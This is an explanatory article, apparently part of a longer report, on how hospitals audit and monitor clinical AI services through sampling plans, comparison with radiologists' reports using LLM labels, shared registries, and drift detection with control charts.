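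Repeated inspections make a persistent fault easier to catch. With 8 defects allowed, a service with a steady 10% defect rate passes a single inspection 59% of the time, but passes six in a row only about 4% of the time. Repetition also produces more false alarms. With 2 defects allowed, a service with a steady 1% defect rate has a 44% chance of failing at least one of 12 monthly inspections. Disconnecting a service over a single failure under that rule would be unreasonable.

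All these figures hold only if the inspector recognises every defect. If the inspector overlooks one defect in five, a batch with 10% defects appears to have 8%, and its chance of passing when 2 defects are allowed rises from 1% to 4%.

### What a hospital's batch is not

A factory can return a rejected delivery or inspect every item and replace the bad ones, but doctors have usually already used the AI's results by the time of an audit. Moscow's weekly checks after a failed inspection may protect later patients, but helping those in the failed batch would require reviewing its remaining studies. *Attribute Sampling Plans* calls the factory equivalent *rectification* and notes that companies often use it for records produced in-house.

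According to the older edition of ISO 2859-1, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Procedure for Inspection by Attributes* (2000), the method relies on the "economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance" to make suppliers maintain their average quality, while limiting the risk from an occasional poor batch. Moscow's payments to developers fit this logic well. But a satisfactory average over many months does little to help a patient whose scan the AI processed in a bad month.

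Factory batches are also more uniform than batches of medical studies. According to the Department of Defense, a batch should as far as possible contain one type of product, made under essentially the same conditions and at about the same time. A month of mammograms from Moscow came from up to 112 facilities, with machines from ten manufacturers. If each facility sent the same number and the AI failed on every study from one of them, only 0.9% of the batch would be defective. The batch would pass about 96% of the time, even with just 2 defects allowed. To find such a fault, a hospital group has to treat each site or type of scanner as a separate batch, which multiplies the number of studies to review.

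### A sampling plan for missed leukaemia

The same arithmetic applies to diagnostic errors if somebody can establish the right answer for each sampled case. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan of this kind at a Mayo Clinic laboratory. The laboratory looks for cancer cells that remain after treatment for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer. A machine measures markers on up to a million cells from each sample, the AI sorts the cells into normal and abnormal, and a technologist checks and corrects the result.

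A technologist can easily notice a false alarm by looking at the cells the AI has marked as abnormal. Missed cancer cells are much harder to find because they could be in any of the groups of normal cells. The laboratory therefore audits only cases it has reported as negative, of which there are about 444 every six months. Senior staff re-read 14 of these each month, chosen at random, for a total of 84 every six months. The laboratory investigates if more than one is a false negative.

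Seheult and colleagues chose these numbers to give 95% confidence that at least 95% of the negative reports are correct. Because 84 is a large part of 444, they used the hypergeometric distribution:

P(pass) = Σ (from m = 0 to c) of C(D, m) × C(N − D, n − m) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. N is 444, n is 84, c is 1, and D is the unknown number of false negatives among the 444. If D were 23, just over 5% of the reports would be wrong, and the laboratory would pass the audit about 5% of the time, as it intended when it designed the plan.

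The audit is much less informative about lower error rates. With 9 false negatives, or 2% of the reports, the laboratory would pass about 47% of the time and would fail and investigate about 53% of the time.

In the first cycle, from May to November 2024, three senior staff who had not worked on the original reports confirmed 83 of the 84 negatives and found one false negative, so the laboratory passed. This result is compatible with one to about 22 errors among the 444 reports. It also reflects the combined performance of the AI and the technologists. In the same six months, the AI alone missed 13 positive cases out of 874, and the technologists caught them.

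### Why rare misses escape

The Mayo plan works with 84 cases partly because the disease is common in that laboratory. In its validation study, 129 of the 240 samples were positive. Serious disease is far rarer in screening and in most chest X-ray work.

In the chest X-ray example, 10 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. If the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, it misses 3 cancers per 1,000 patients instead of 1. Missed cancers triple, but the share of all studies with a miss rises only from 0.1% to 0.3%. A random sample of 80 studies contains no miss 92% of the time before the decline and 79% of the time after it, so a monthly audit of that size would usually find nothing in either case.

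For a 95% chance of including at least one miss, the sample size n must satisfy (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the proportion of studies with a miss. This gives roughly n = 3/p, or about 1,000 studies at a rate of 0.3%. Finding one miss would not prove that the AI had got worse, because 1,000 studies would contain at least one miss 63% of the time at the original sensitivity. To detect a decline with the customary 5% risk of a false alarm and 10% risk of overlooking a real one, the hospital would need nearly 4,000 random studies, each with a reliable diagnosis, and would allow up to seven misses.

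Starting from patients known to have cancer is far more efficient. Reviewing 33 confirmed cancers and allowing up to six misses can distinguish 90% sensitivity from 70% within the same two limits. But those 33 patients would be spread across about 3,300 X-rays, and the hospital would have to wait for their diagnoses and link them to the earlier images.

Moscow's clinical review of the mammography service Celsus shows how little disease a random sample can contain. Vasilev and colleagues drew 20 studies a month at first and 80 a month later, for a total of 1,160 over 22 months. Only 47 were in categories 4 to 6 of BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. These categories cover suspicious findings (38 studies), findings highly suggestive of cancer, and proven cancer. At that rate, a sample of 80 would contain about three such studies. If the AI's sensitivity for them fell from 90% to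 70%, the expected number of misses would rise only from about 0.3 to 1 per month. An expert could still learn much from the sample about false alarms and badly placed marks, which are common enough to appear in it.

### Sampling by AI result

Moscow's split of 60 flagged and 20 unflagged studies gives inspectors more marks to check, but they have to weight the results to estimate the defect rate of the whole batch:

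batch defect rate = f × d₁ + (1 − f) × d₀

where f is the share of the batch that the AI flagged, d₁ is the defect rate among the sampled flagged studies, and d₀ is the rate among the unflagged ones.

Suppose the AI flags 10% of the studies in a batch, and experts review a sample of 60 flagged and 20 unflagged studies. They find 6 defects among the flagged studies and none among the unflagged. The sample's defect rate is 7.5%, close to the programme's limit. Weighting each group by its share of the batch gives an estimated defect rate of 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0%, or 1%.

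This second figure is unbiased but very uncertain. Finding no defects in 20 studies is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 14%. The unflagged group is nine tenths of the batch, so the overall rate could still be above 10%. Inspectors put three quarters of their effort into the flagged tenth of the batch, so they learn its defect rate much more precisely than the rate in the rest.

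The uneven sample also invalidates the risks that Chetverikov and colleagues calculated, since these assume that every study has the same chance of selection. If 10% of the unflagged studies and none of the flagged ones were defective, the batch would have 9% defects. With 2 defects allowed, a simple random sample of 80 would pass this batch about 2% of the time, while the 60:20 sample would pass it 68% of the time. Where sampling by group is appropriate, the Department of Defense standard avoids this problem by making each group's share of the sample proportional to its size.

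An uneven sample is still a good choice if the hospital mainly wants to check the AI's marks. The hospital should then set a separate defect limit for each group instead of adding the defects together. But dividing studies by AI result does little to help find rare misses. All the false negatives are in the unflagged group, but at 1% prevalence that group is so large that they are almost as rare there as among all the studies.

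### Random or targeted review

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have faced this problem for decades. US rules require them to re-read at least 10% of the smears their staff interpreted as negative. According to PathologyOutlines, a qualified colleague does this before the laboratory issues the results, so the laboratory can still correct the patient's result. A retrospective audit of an AI service usually comes too late for that.

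If the 10% were chosen at random, it would include only about a tenth of the misses. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* counts 613 potential false negatives among about three million smears taken in Poland's screening programme between 2010 and 2013, or 2.1 per 10,000 negative results. Laboratories would have had to re-read nearly 300,000 smears to cover a random tenth of the negatives, and these would have included about 61 of the 613. The number of real misses may be even lower, since expert review can conclude that a smear taken before a cancer diagnosis really was negative.

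Targeted review examines cases where errors are more likely. *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives* reports a re-reading of 183 negative smears. Reviewers confirmed that all 122 smears from women without cervical disease were negative. The other 61 came from women who developed cervical cancer within five and a half years. Reviewers judged 16 of these smears abnormal, or 27.1% of those they could assess.

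The difference in yield is very large, but it depended on knowing which women later had cancer, which a hospital learns only after they are diagnosed. Reviewers who know that a patient developed cancer may also be quicker to see something suspicious in the old image. To guard against this, experts in the Polish audit re-read 960 randomly selected slides along with 431 suspected false negatives.

New York State's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed that the 10% of cases re-read should include both randomly selected cases and cases from patients at increased risk, judged from clinical information or previous results. For a chest X-ray service, the patients at increased risk might be those whose doctors had mentioned that they were coughing up blood.

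Software can also help choose which studies experts re-read. Suppose that 1,000 negative studies contain 10 misses. A random selection of 100 would include one of them on average. If a second program ranked all 1,000 by how likely each was to contain a miss, and its top 100 included five of the misses, experts could find five times as many for the same work. The gain depends on the quality of the ranking. A program trained on similar images may overlook the same findings as the first, in which case it would rank the worst misses near the bottom.

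In the simplest version, reviewers re-read the studies whose AI score fell just short of the threshold. This might have caught one of the Mayo laboratory's misses, in which the AI detected 17 leukaemia cells and the cutoff was 20. The other 12 cases that the AI missed had unusual cell markers, and five of them lacked CD5, a marker typical of this leukaemia. The false negative in the random audit also lacked CD5. If a patient's earlier tests had shown cancer cells without CD5, there would be good reason to review a later negative result.

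Targeted review cannot by itself show how often the AI is wrong. A hospital that finds five misses in 100 high-risk studies doesn't know whether the overall rate is 1% or 0.1%. It also can't compare this month with last month if the selection method has changed. A mixed design solves most of this by using a random sample to estimate the rate and a targeted sample to find individual errors. Alternatively, the hospital can give every study a known chance of selection, higher for the risky ones, and weight the results accordingly.

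### Reviewing less after good results

Experts' time is scarce, so it makes sense to review fewer studies when a service has performed well. One way is to stop an audit early. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a plan in which the inspector draws 80 items and passes the batch if there are 2 defects or fewer, or fails it if there are 5 or more. With 3 or 4 defects, the inspector draws another 80 and passes the batch if the combined total is no more than 6. A service with 1% defects would need the second sample less than 5% of the time, so its audits would average about 84 studies, compared with 125 in the equivalent single-sample plan.

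The ISO standard and its forerunner also adjust the inspection from batch to batch. Under the American rules, inspectors start with *normal* inspection and switch to *tightened* inspection if two batches fail within any five in a row. They return to normal after five consecutive passes. If five batches fail during tightened inspection, they stop accepting batches under the plan until the supplier corrects the problem. They may switch to *reduced* inspection after ten consecutive passes if the total number of defects is low and production is steady, but a single failed batch ends it.

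In the textbook's example, for a limit of 1.5%, normal inspection samples 125 items and allows 5 defects. Tightened inspection samples the same number but allows only 3, and the ISO version of reduced inspection samples 50 and also allows 3. Switching from normal to reduced inspection after good results therefore cuts labour by 60%, but makes a bad batch more likely to pass.

ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the new edition of ISO 2859-1, also allows *skip-lot* inspection. Once the supplier and product have qualified, inspectors check only some batches, chosen at random, and skip the rest entirely. The standard limits all of this to a continuing series of batches from one producer using one production process.

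For an AI service, that condition is hard to satisfy for long. An update or a new scanner can change the software's behaviour overnight. Ten good months with the old version are weak evidence about the new one, so a hospital should return to normal inspection after any significant change. If the change comes in the middle of a reporting period, one batch contains the output of two different systems. Industry often fails to apply switching rules too. ISO's companion standard for isolated batches (2020) lists reasons such as intermittent production and mixed sources, and adds that some of them may not be valid.

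A hospital could also taper its review of a newly installed service. For example, an expert could check every result for the first 100 patients before anyone acts on it, review the results for the next 400 after staff have acted on them, and then check only a weekly sample.

If the expert found no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 cases without a serious error, the upper limit would be 0.6%. But at 1% prevalence, only about five of those 500 patients would have the disease. Even if the AI found all five, its sensitivity could still be as low as 55%.

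## The case for comparing every AI result with the clinical report

A monthly sample of 80 studies will contain very few missed diseases. Radiologists have already written reports on nearly every study the AI has processed, so supporters of full comparison want software to check each AI result against the matching report. Experts would then need to review only the studies where the two disagree.

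Comparing every AI result with the clinical report provides more cases than a sample. In the earlier chest X-ray example, a hospital needed nearly 4,000 random studies, each with a reliable diagnosis, to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70%. Few departments could ask experts to re-read that many, but one that takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year produces 4,000 reports in about a month. A full comparison also covers every site and scanner, so finding a fault on one machine doesn't depend on whether a sample happens to include its studies.

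The method is still far from routine. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. In their own 2024 interviews, interviewees also expressed doubts about using software to read the reports, because few people had tested this for monitoring AI.

### The pneumothorax audit

The Royal College of Radiologists gives simple and in-depth versions of a protocol for auditing an AI that looks for pneumothorax on chest X-rays. The hospital first runs the audit in shadow mode, with the AI's results hidden from clinicians, and repeats it once the AI is live.

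In the simple form, a reviewer takes every X-ray that the AI flagged over a set period, reads the report, looks at the image and decides whether the flag was right. This gives the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flags that are correct:

PPV = TP / (TP + FP)

TP is the number of true positives (correct flags) and FP is the number of false positives. If the AI flagged 60 X-rays and the reviewer confirmed 45, the PPV is 75%. The reviewer also checks whether emergency department staff had recognised each confirmed pneumothorax before the radiologist's report arrived.

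The simple audit cannot measure sensitivity because it covers only flagged X-rays. The PPV would be 75% whether the AI missed 5 pneumothoraces or 50. The College says that departments without the right software can get "equivalent assurance on a smaller scale" from targeted manual review, but this overstates the assurance if they review only flagged studies.

The in-depth form uses the reports on all the X-rays. Software searches them for pneumothorax, ignoring negative phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and matches the results to the AI's findings. An expert radiologist ideally settles any disagreement. The hospital can then also count true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN), and calculate three more measures:

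Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Negative predictive value = TN / (TN + FN)

The protocol defines a false positive as a flag that the report does not confirm. Taken literally, this counts the AI as wrong when it finds a pneumothorax that the radiologist overlooked. The hospital should therefore fill in the four counts only after the expert has settled the disagreements. The College recommends manual review for calculating sensitivity and specificity.

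The overlooked cases are valuable in themselves, because they show what the AI could add. The College measures this with the *enhanced detection rate* (EDR):

EDR = additional true positives detected by the AI / all confirmed cases

*Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* provides the numbers needed to calculate the EDR for intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). The study compared a commercial AI with the original reports on 4,946 emergency head CTs from 18 hospitals. Both found bleeding on 205 scans, and they disagreed on 162. A neuroradiologist reviewed the 162 and confirmed bleeding on 62, of which the reports had identified 33 and the AI the other 29. The EDR is therefore 29 / (205 + 33 + 29), or 10.9%. The neuroradiologist had to review only 3.3% of the scans to get this figure. Of the bleeds missing from the reports,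 85% were from outside regular working hours, which suggests the AI would be most useful then.

The EDR requires shadow mode because once radiologists can see the AI's marks, they may report a pneumothorax they would otherwise have missed, and the AI and the report will then agree. After the AI goes live, the hospital instead compares how often radiologists and emergency doctors detect pneumothorax with how often they did before.

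### When disagreement rises

The College also gives an example of a trigger for action. If disagreement between the AI and the radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audit cycles, the hospital could review the affected cases and monitor all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understands the cause. The hospital can detect such a change without having experts settle every disagreement, as long as it uses the same method each time.

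Comparing every result also makes it easier to tell a real rise in disagreements from chance. If the hospital compares 100 studies in each cycle, an increase from 3 disagreements to 8 could be chance, but if it compares 1,000, an increase from 30 to 80 almost certainly isn't.

A total disagreement rate is nevertheless a poor guide to missed disease. At 1% prevalence, software that flagged nobody would have a disagreement rate of only 1%, which looks better than the 3% starting rate in the College's example. This is the *accuracy paradox*, in which high overall accuracy hides poor performance on a rare disease. The College's guidance cites a case study of the paradox, *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025), alongside its advice that vendors should teach users which errors an algorithm is prone to. To avoid the paradox, a hospital can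 track two rates separately: how often the AI flags a study that the radiologist called normal, and how often it misses disease that the radiologist reported.

### Turning a report into a label

To compare thousands of reports, software has to reduce each one to a label, such as "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) describes three generations of such software. The oldest uses keyword rules and medical dictionaries. It has trouble with double negatives and phrases such as "possible pneumonia", and radiologists often use words that the dictionaries don't contain. One analysis found that RadLex, a standard vocabulary for radiology, lacked nearly a third of the terms clinicians used.

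The next generation, which includes models such as BERT, learns from reports that people have already labelled. Large language models (LLMs) need no such training for each task, only a written instruction, or prompt. The *Assess-AI FAQs* from the American College of Radiology (ACR) include an example prompt for having the model answer "positive" or "negative" to whether the radiologist reports intracranial haemorrhage.

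Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, tested nine LLMs on the reports of 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. A commercial AI had checked all the scans for bleeding and flagged 4.9% of them. Two radiologists read 1,726 of the reports, including all those where the LLMs' majority answer differed from the AI's result. They found 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify, for instance because the radiologist had written only that nothing had changed.

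On the remaining 1,490 reports, the best model correctly classified 85% of those that described bleeding and 72% of those that did not. It would probably do better on ordinary reports, since the radiologists had concentrated on the disputed ones. But some errors were systematic. The prompt for "intracranial" bleeding listed no exclusions, and the models often counted scalp bruises.

Flanders and colleagues recommend a vote among several LLMs. A vote can correct random errors, but not an error that most of the models share, such as the one about scalp bruises. The imaging AI agreed more closely with the vote of all nine models than with GPT-4o alone (0.57 versus 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). This doesn't prove that the vote's labels are right, because the AI may be wrong. It does show that an AI's score can change when only the labelling method changes.

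A single model did much better in a study of 332,809 head CTs from 37 radiology practices, done by Rohren and colleagues and summarised by Flanders and colleagues. Reviewers checked 200 of the cases and found that the LLM had misread one report. According to *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*, that report described the bleed outside the "Impression", the section where the radiologist sums up. Flanders and colleagues gave their own models only this section, so those models may have missed bleeds in the same way. Flanders and colleagues also say that all 200 cases came from the 4% of scans that the AI had flagged. If so, the check gives little information about how well the LLM reads reports on the other 96%, which is where the AI's misses would be.

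Patient privacy limits the choice of model. According to *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports using GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B*, a hospital needs either a secure cloud service or an LLM it can run on its own computers. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) applied a locally run model to a whole archive of reports, and the model produced no output for 75,452 of them. A comparison meant to cover every result may therefore have gaps, and the hospital should state how many reports it could not use.

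### How wrong labels distort a rare finding

Even a small rate of labelling errors can make a good AI look bad. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which (1%) show a pneumothorax, and the AI flags exactly those 100. An LLM labels the reports for those 100 correctly but wrongly labels 1% of the other 9,900 as pneumothorax, which adds 99 false positives. The hospital therefore counts 199 pneumothoraces, of which the AI found 100, so the AI's apparent sensitivity is about 50% when its true sensitivity is 100%.

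In general, if the LLM and the AI make their errors independently,

apparent sensitivity = [p × a × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − b) × (1 − Sp)] / [p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)]

where p is the prevalence, Se and Sp are the AI's true sensitivity and specificity, and a and b are the LLM's sensitivity and specificity in reading the reports. If the disease is rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so even a small value of 1 − b adds many false labels.

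Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 cases and a disease prevalence of 10%. When the LLM's specificity fell from 100% to 90%, the apparent sensitivity of a perfect AI fell to about 53%. Their abstract gives this result for a specificity of 95%, but the formula gives 69% at that specificity, and their results section agrees with the formula. They conclude that prompts for rare findings should prioritize avoiding false positives.

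Expert review removes most of this distortion. In the pneumothorax example, all 99 false labels would show up as disagreements, since the AI flagged none of those X-rays. A reviewer would have to check 99 studies out of 10,000, and a glance at the report would often be enough. The opposite error is harder to catch, because if the AI misses a pneumothorax and the LLM overlooks it in the report, the two agree and nobody looks at the study.

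A hospital that only wants to follow a trend can tolerate some false labels. If the AI's sensitivity in the example fell from 90% to 70%, its apparent sensitivity would fall from 45% to 35%. The decline would look half as large but still be visible. However, a new version of the LLM, or a change in how radiologists word their reports, could produce a similar drop even if the AI's performance had not changed.

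### A year of head scans at Emory

In *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*, Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025) at Emory University in the US used this method to find out which bleeds a commercial AI misses. They had GPT-4o label a year of head CT reports for bleeding and for its type, location, age and size, using a prompt developed on 400 reports and tested on 100 others. After they excluded uncertain cases and bleeding after surgery, 48,208 scans remained, of which 3,136 were labelled as haemorrhage.

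The AI had a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 97.4% against these labels. The figures in its US Food and Drug Administration clearance were 93.6% and 92.3%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, also found a higher pooled sensitivity of 94.5% for such software.

The detailed labels showed where the AI was weak:

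| Type of haemorrhage | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Acute | 86.8% |
| Subacute | 69.2% |
| Chronic | 66.8% |
| Large (over 10 mm) | 95.9% |
| Small | 75.2% |
| In several compartments of the head | 93.6% |
| In one compartment | 77.8% |

A monthly sample of 80 random scans would contain about five haemorrhages at this prevalence, far too few for such a breakdown.

The team later extended the evaluation to 101,944 scans from 17 hospitals. *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI* (Willemink, 2026) reports that specificity remained high, at 97.6%, but sensitivity for outpatients was only 72.2%. Willemink suspects that the developer trained the AI mainly on emergency patients with obvious, recent bleeds, although the developer has not disclosed its training data. If he is right, a hospital that extended the AI from its emergency department to outpatients would get worse results for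 the outpatients.

The AI's shortfall against its clearance figures is less certain, because the first evaluation depends heavily on the labels. In the test on 100 reports, GPT-4o had a specificity of 97% for haemorrhage and its subtypes. If that held for all 48,208 scans, about 1,400 of the 3,136 haemorrhage labels would be false, and by the formula above, even a perfect AI would have appeared to find only 56% of haemorrhages. Since this AI scored 81.5%, GPT-4o was probably more accurate than the test suggested. But if GPT-4o's specificity was 99%, the AI's true sensitivity would be about 95%, slightly above the clearance figure. A test on 100 reports is too small to distinguish 97% from 99%. The differences between types of haemorrhage are more convincing, although radiologists may describe small and old bleeds less clearly, which would lead to more false labels for them.

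### Where the errors are

Full comparison saves experts' time only if most errors are among the disagreements. Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, provide a useful test of this from Moscow. Between April 2022 and December 2024, three AI services processed 439,542 head CTs from 67 hospitals. Two experts read a sample of 3,409, whether or not the AI and the radiologist had agreed. The paper's counts can be arranged as follows:

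| AI's result | Radiologist's report | Studies | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | Bleeding | 1,044 | Bleeding in all |
| Bleeding | No bleeding | 305 | Bleeding in 12 |
| No bleeding | Bleeding | 49 | Bleeding in 45 |
| No bleeding | No bleeding | 2,011 | Bleeding in none |

The AI and the radiologists disagreed on 354 scans (10.4%), and those scans contained every error that either had made. An expert reading only those scans would have found all 45 bleeds that the AI missed and all 12 that the radiologists missed, with about a tenth of the work of reading every scan. The radiologists missed those 12 bleeds even though the AI had flagged them and they could see its results.

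This is strong support for the method, but it comes from only 12 misses by radiologists. Khoruzhaya and colleagues calculate that, with so few, the AI could also miss up to 26.5% of what radiologists miss. The experts also saw both earlier results before giving their verdict, which may have made them less likely to overrule those results when they agreed.

The AI services' errors resembled those in the other studies of head CTs. Of the bleeds the AI missed, 75% were subarachnoid, meaning in the space around the brain. Small bleeds near bone were another common problem. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* found the same two weaknesses, with 42.4% of the AI's misses in the subarachnoid space and 48.5% just under the skull. Labelling errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern at Emory.

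The Moscow services differed more in false alarms than in misses. Sensitivity ranged from 93.2% to 97.4%, but specificity was 75.4% for one service, compared with 91.2% and 92.3% for the others. These figures may not apply to all the scans that the services processed. The paper describes the sample as random, yet the share of scans with bleeding was 48% for one service and 21% for another. If the sample contained too many flagged scans, sensitivity would look higher than it was. The sample also excluded studies with technical defects, which inspectors in the same programme count separately.

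How much work a full comparison saves depends on the AI's task. On head CTs, where the comparison covers one narrow question, the AI and the clinical report disagreed on 3.3% of scans in the 18-hospital study and 10.4% in Moscow's sample. In the NHS lung cancer trial, where the AI looked for any abnormality on a chest X-ray, they disagreed on 30.3%. At that rate, an expert would have to review nearly a third of all studies, so a busy hospital would need to narrow the question, for example to suspected cancer, or review only a sample of the disagreements.

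### Registries that pool the comparisons

A single hospital that finds a disagreement rate of 6% cannot tell whether this is normal. The ACR's Assess-AI registry provides a benchmark. Participating hospitals submit the AI's results, the radiologists' reports, technical data about each scan and basic facts about the patient. They remove anything that identifies the patient except the date of the study. An LLM then labels the reports, and the registry calculates how often the labels agree with the AI. The ACR calls these labels "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked them.

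According to the *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025), a hospital can see its monthly agreement rate for each AI product and task next to the national rate with its 95% confidence interval. The ACR also offers comparisons with similar hospitals, such as those in the same region or with the same level of trauma care. Hospitals cannot see each other's results. A separate, continuously updated page shows whether the registry has received all the data for each study, so staff can notice when a feed has stopped.

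An agreement rate below the national one does not prove that the AI is performing badly, because the hospital may treat more patients with small or old bleeds, or its radiologists may write reports that are harder for the LLM to classify. A normal rate is not very reassuring either, because of the accuracy paradox. With the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence from the first Emory evaluation, the AI and the reports agree on 96.4% of scans. If the AI's sensitivity fell by 20 percentage points, it would miss more than 600 additional bleeds a year, but agreement would fall only to 95.1%.

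The list of individual disagreements is more useful. A hospital can download it, match the cases to its own patient records behind its firewall, and look for the cause. If most of the new disagreements are bleeds that the AI missed on one scanner, for example, staff can check that scanner's settings and warn radiologists not to rely on the AI for its scans. The UK's equivalent, the Royal College of Radiologists' registry, could not support this kind of investigation when Chow and colleagues described it in 2025, because it recorded where hospitals used AI but not how well the AI performed.

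## The case for continuous monitoring without a reference diagnosis

Comparing the AI with the clinical report works only once a radiologist has written a reliable report, and supporters of continuous monitoring would rather not wait for one. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why a reference diagnosis may come late or never. An outcome can take weeks or months to appear, and few hospitals can pay experts to diagnose every study a second time. Software that extracts diagnoses from reports is cheaper, but drift can affect it too. For example, doctors tend to write more negatively about obese patients, so a rise in the number of such patients could distort the extracted diagnoses.

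Three things are available as soon as the AI has processed a study: the image and its settings, the AI's output, and the outputs of any other models that analyse the same image. The hospital can compare each of these with a baseline from a period when the AI worked well. Guan and colleagues write the rule for an alarm as

δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

P_ref is the distribution of some quantity in the baseline (how often each value occurs), and P_cur is its distribution in recent studies. δ measures the distance between the two, and ε is the alarm threshold. The same rule works for inputs and outputs.

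### Comparing new scans with old ones

Some changes in the input are easy to detect. At the Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues receive an alert when a new scanner model appears in the data, or when a setting such as slice thickness falls outside the range they have seen before. A change in the mix of familiar values is harder to judge and calls for a distance measure. One that they use is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD):

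JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

Here pᵢ is the share of baseline studies in category i, and qᵢ is this week's share. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. If 10% of a hospital's baseline CT scans had thin slices and 40% of this week's do, the divergence is 0.09.

Whether a divergence of 0.09 is large depends on the number of scans and categories. If a hospital sorts 50 scans a week into 20 equally common categories, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.09. Each hospital therefore has to calculate the divergence for its own stable weeks and set its threshold above the usual range.

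The measure also works for the AI's predictions. Venugopal and colleagues plot the weekly divergence for a triage AI on studies from a single scanner. The divergence crossed the threshold after a software update, and the hospital paused the AI while staff corrected an error in how the system prepared the images. The divergence then returned to normal.

Monitoring one scanner or site at a time makes a local fault much easier to find. If the flag rate doubles from 10.8% to 21.6% at one of 100 equally busy hospitals, the rate for the whole group rises only to 10.9%. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) tested this in a simulation, using a model that predicts from images whether treatment will eliminate a breast cancer. Separate monitors for each site detected drift better than one monitor for the pooled predictions, with F1 scores 1.4–10.3% higher.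 The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real drifts that raise an alarm. But each site has fewer studies than the group, which makes small changes harder to distinguish from chance.

### The Mayo laboratory's reconstruction error

Checking one setting at a time can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. The Mayo Clinic laboratory that looks for leukaemia cells checks all its measurements together. Seheult and colleagues describe four steps:

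1. Software draws 10,000 random cells from the patient's sample and converts their measurements to a common scale.
2. It compresses the measurements by *principal component analysis*, which finds the combinations of markers that varied most in the training data. The laboratory keeps enough of them to account for about 65% of the variation.
3. It reconstructs the original measurements from the compressed version and calculates the distance between the two. This distance is the *reconstruction error*, and it tends to be large for samples unlike the training data.
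4. It sends an alert if the error is more than three standard deviations from the training average, which means below 0.4147 or above 1.7589.

Of the 874 samples in the first six months, 26 (2.97%) triggered an alert. If the errors followed a normal distribution, chance would produce only two or three alerts. In 17 of the 26 samples, more than 40% of the cells were leukaemia cells. The laboratory had trained the AI mostly on patients with very few leukaemia cells left after treatment, so these 17 samples looked unusual even though the disease in them was probably easy to find.

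The other nine alerts were more valuable because they came from samples with cancer cell types that were not in the training data. Three were from patients with mantle cell lymphoma, another blood cancer. In one such sample from the earlier validation study, the AI had classified 400,080 of 418,567 abnormal cells as normal. An alert gives the technologist a reason to check such a sample more carefully.

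However, the alerts probably did not cover all 13 of the AI's misses in the same six months. The AI is unlikely to have missed any of the 17 samples full of leukaemia cells, so even if the other nine alerts all coincided with misses, at least four misses would have raised no alert.

Each alert concerns a single sample. The laboratory declares drift only if at least five samples on the same day deviate in the same direction, which never happened in those six months. That threshold is high for a laboratory that processes about seven samples per working day. If a faulty reagent affected a third of the samples, the rule would detect it on only about one day in 20. The laboratory also runs a prepared test file through the AI at the start of each user's shift and checks that the result exactly matches the stored one. This check catches changes in the software but not in the patients or reagents.

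### Charting the flag rate

The simplest output to monitor is the flag rate. A *control chart* plots the rate for each week between two limits that chance would rarely cross. The conventional limits are three standard deviations either side of the baseline:

limits = p̄ ± 3 √[p̄(1 − p̄) / n]

p̄ is the baseline flag rate and n is the number of studies in the week. The chest X-ray AI in the earlier example flags 10.8% of studies. If the hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week, the standard deviation is 0.98 percentage points, so the limits are 7.9% and 13.7%. With no real change, a week falls outside them about once in 370.

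The effect of several changes on the flag rate is easy to calculate. The AI starts with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of the patients have cancer:

| Change | New flag rate | Compared with the weekly limits |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity falls to 85% | 15.8% | Outside |
| Prevalence doubles to 2% | 11.6% | Inside |
| Sensitivity falls to 70% | 10.6% | Inside |
| AI stops finding any cancer | 9.9% | Inside |

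The chart is good at detecting a sharp rise in false alarms, such as a new X-ray machine might cause. It is almost useless for detecting missed cancers, because nearly all the flags are on healthy patients. Even if the AI stopped finding any cancer, the flag rate would usually stay within the limits.

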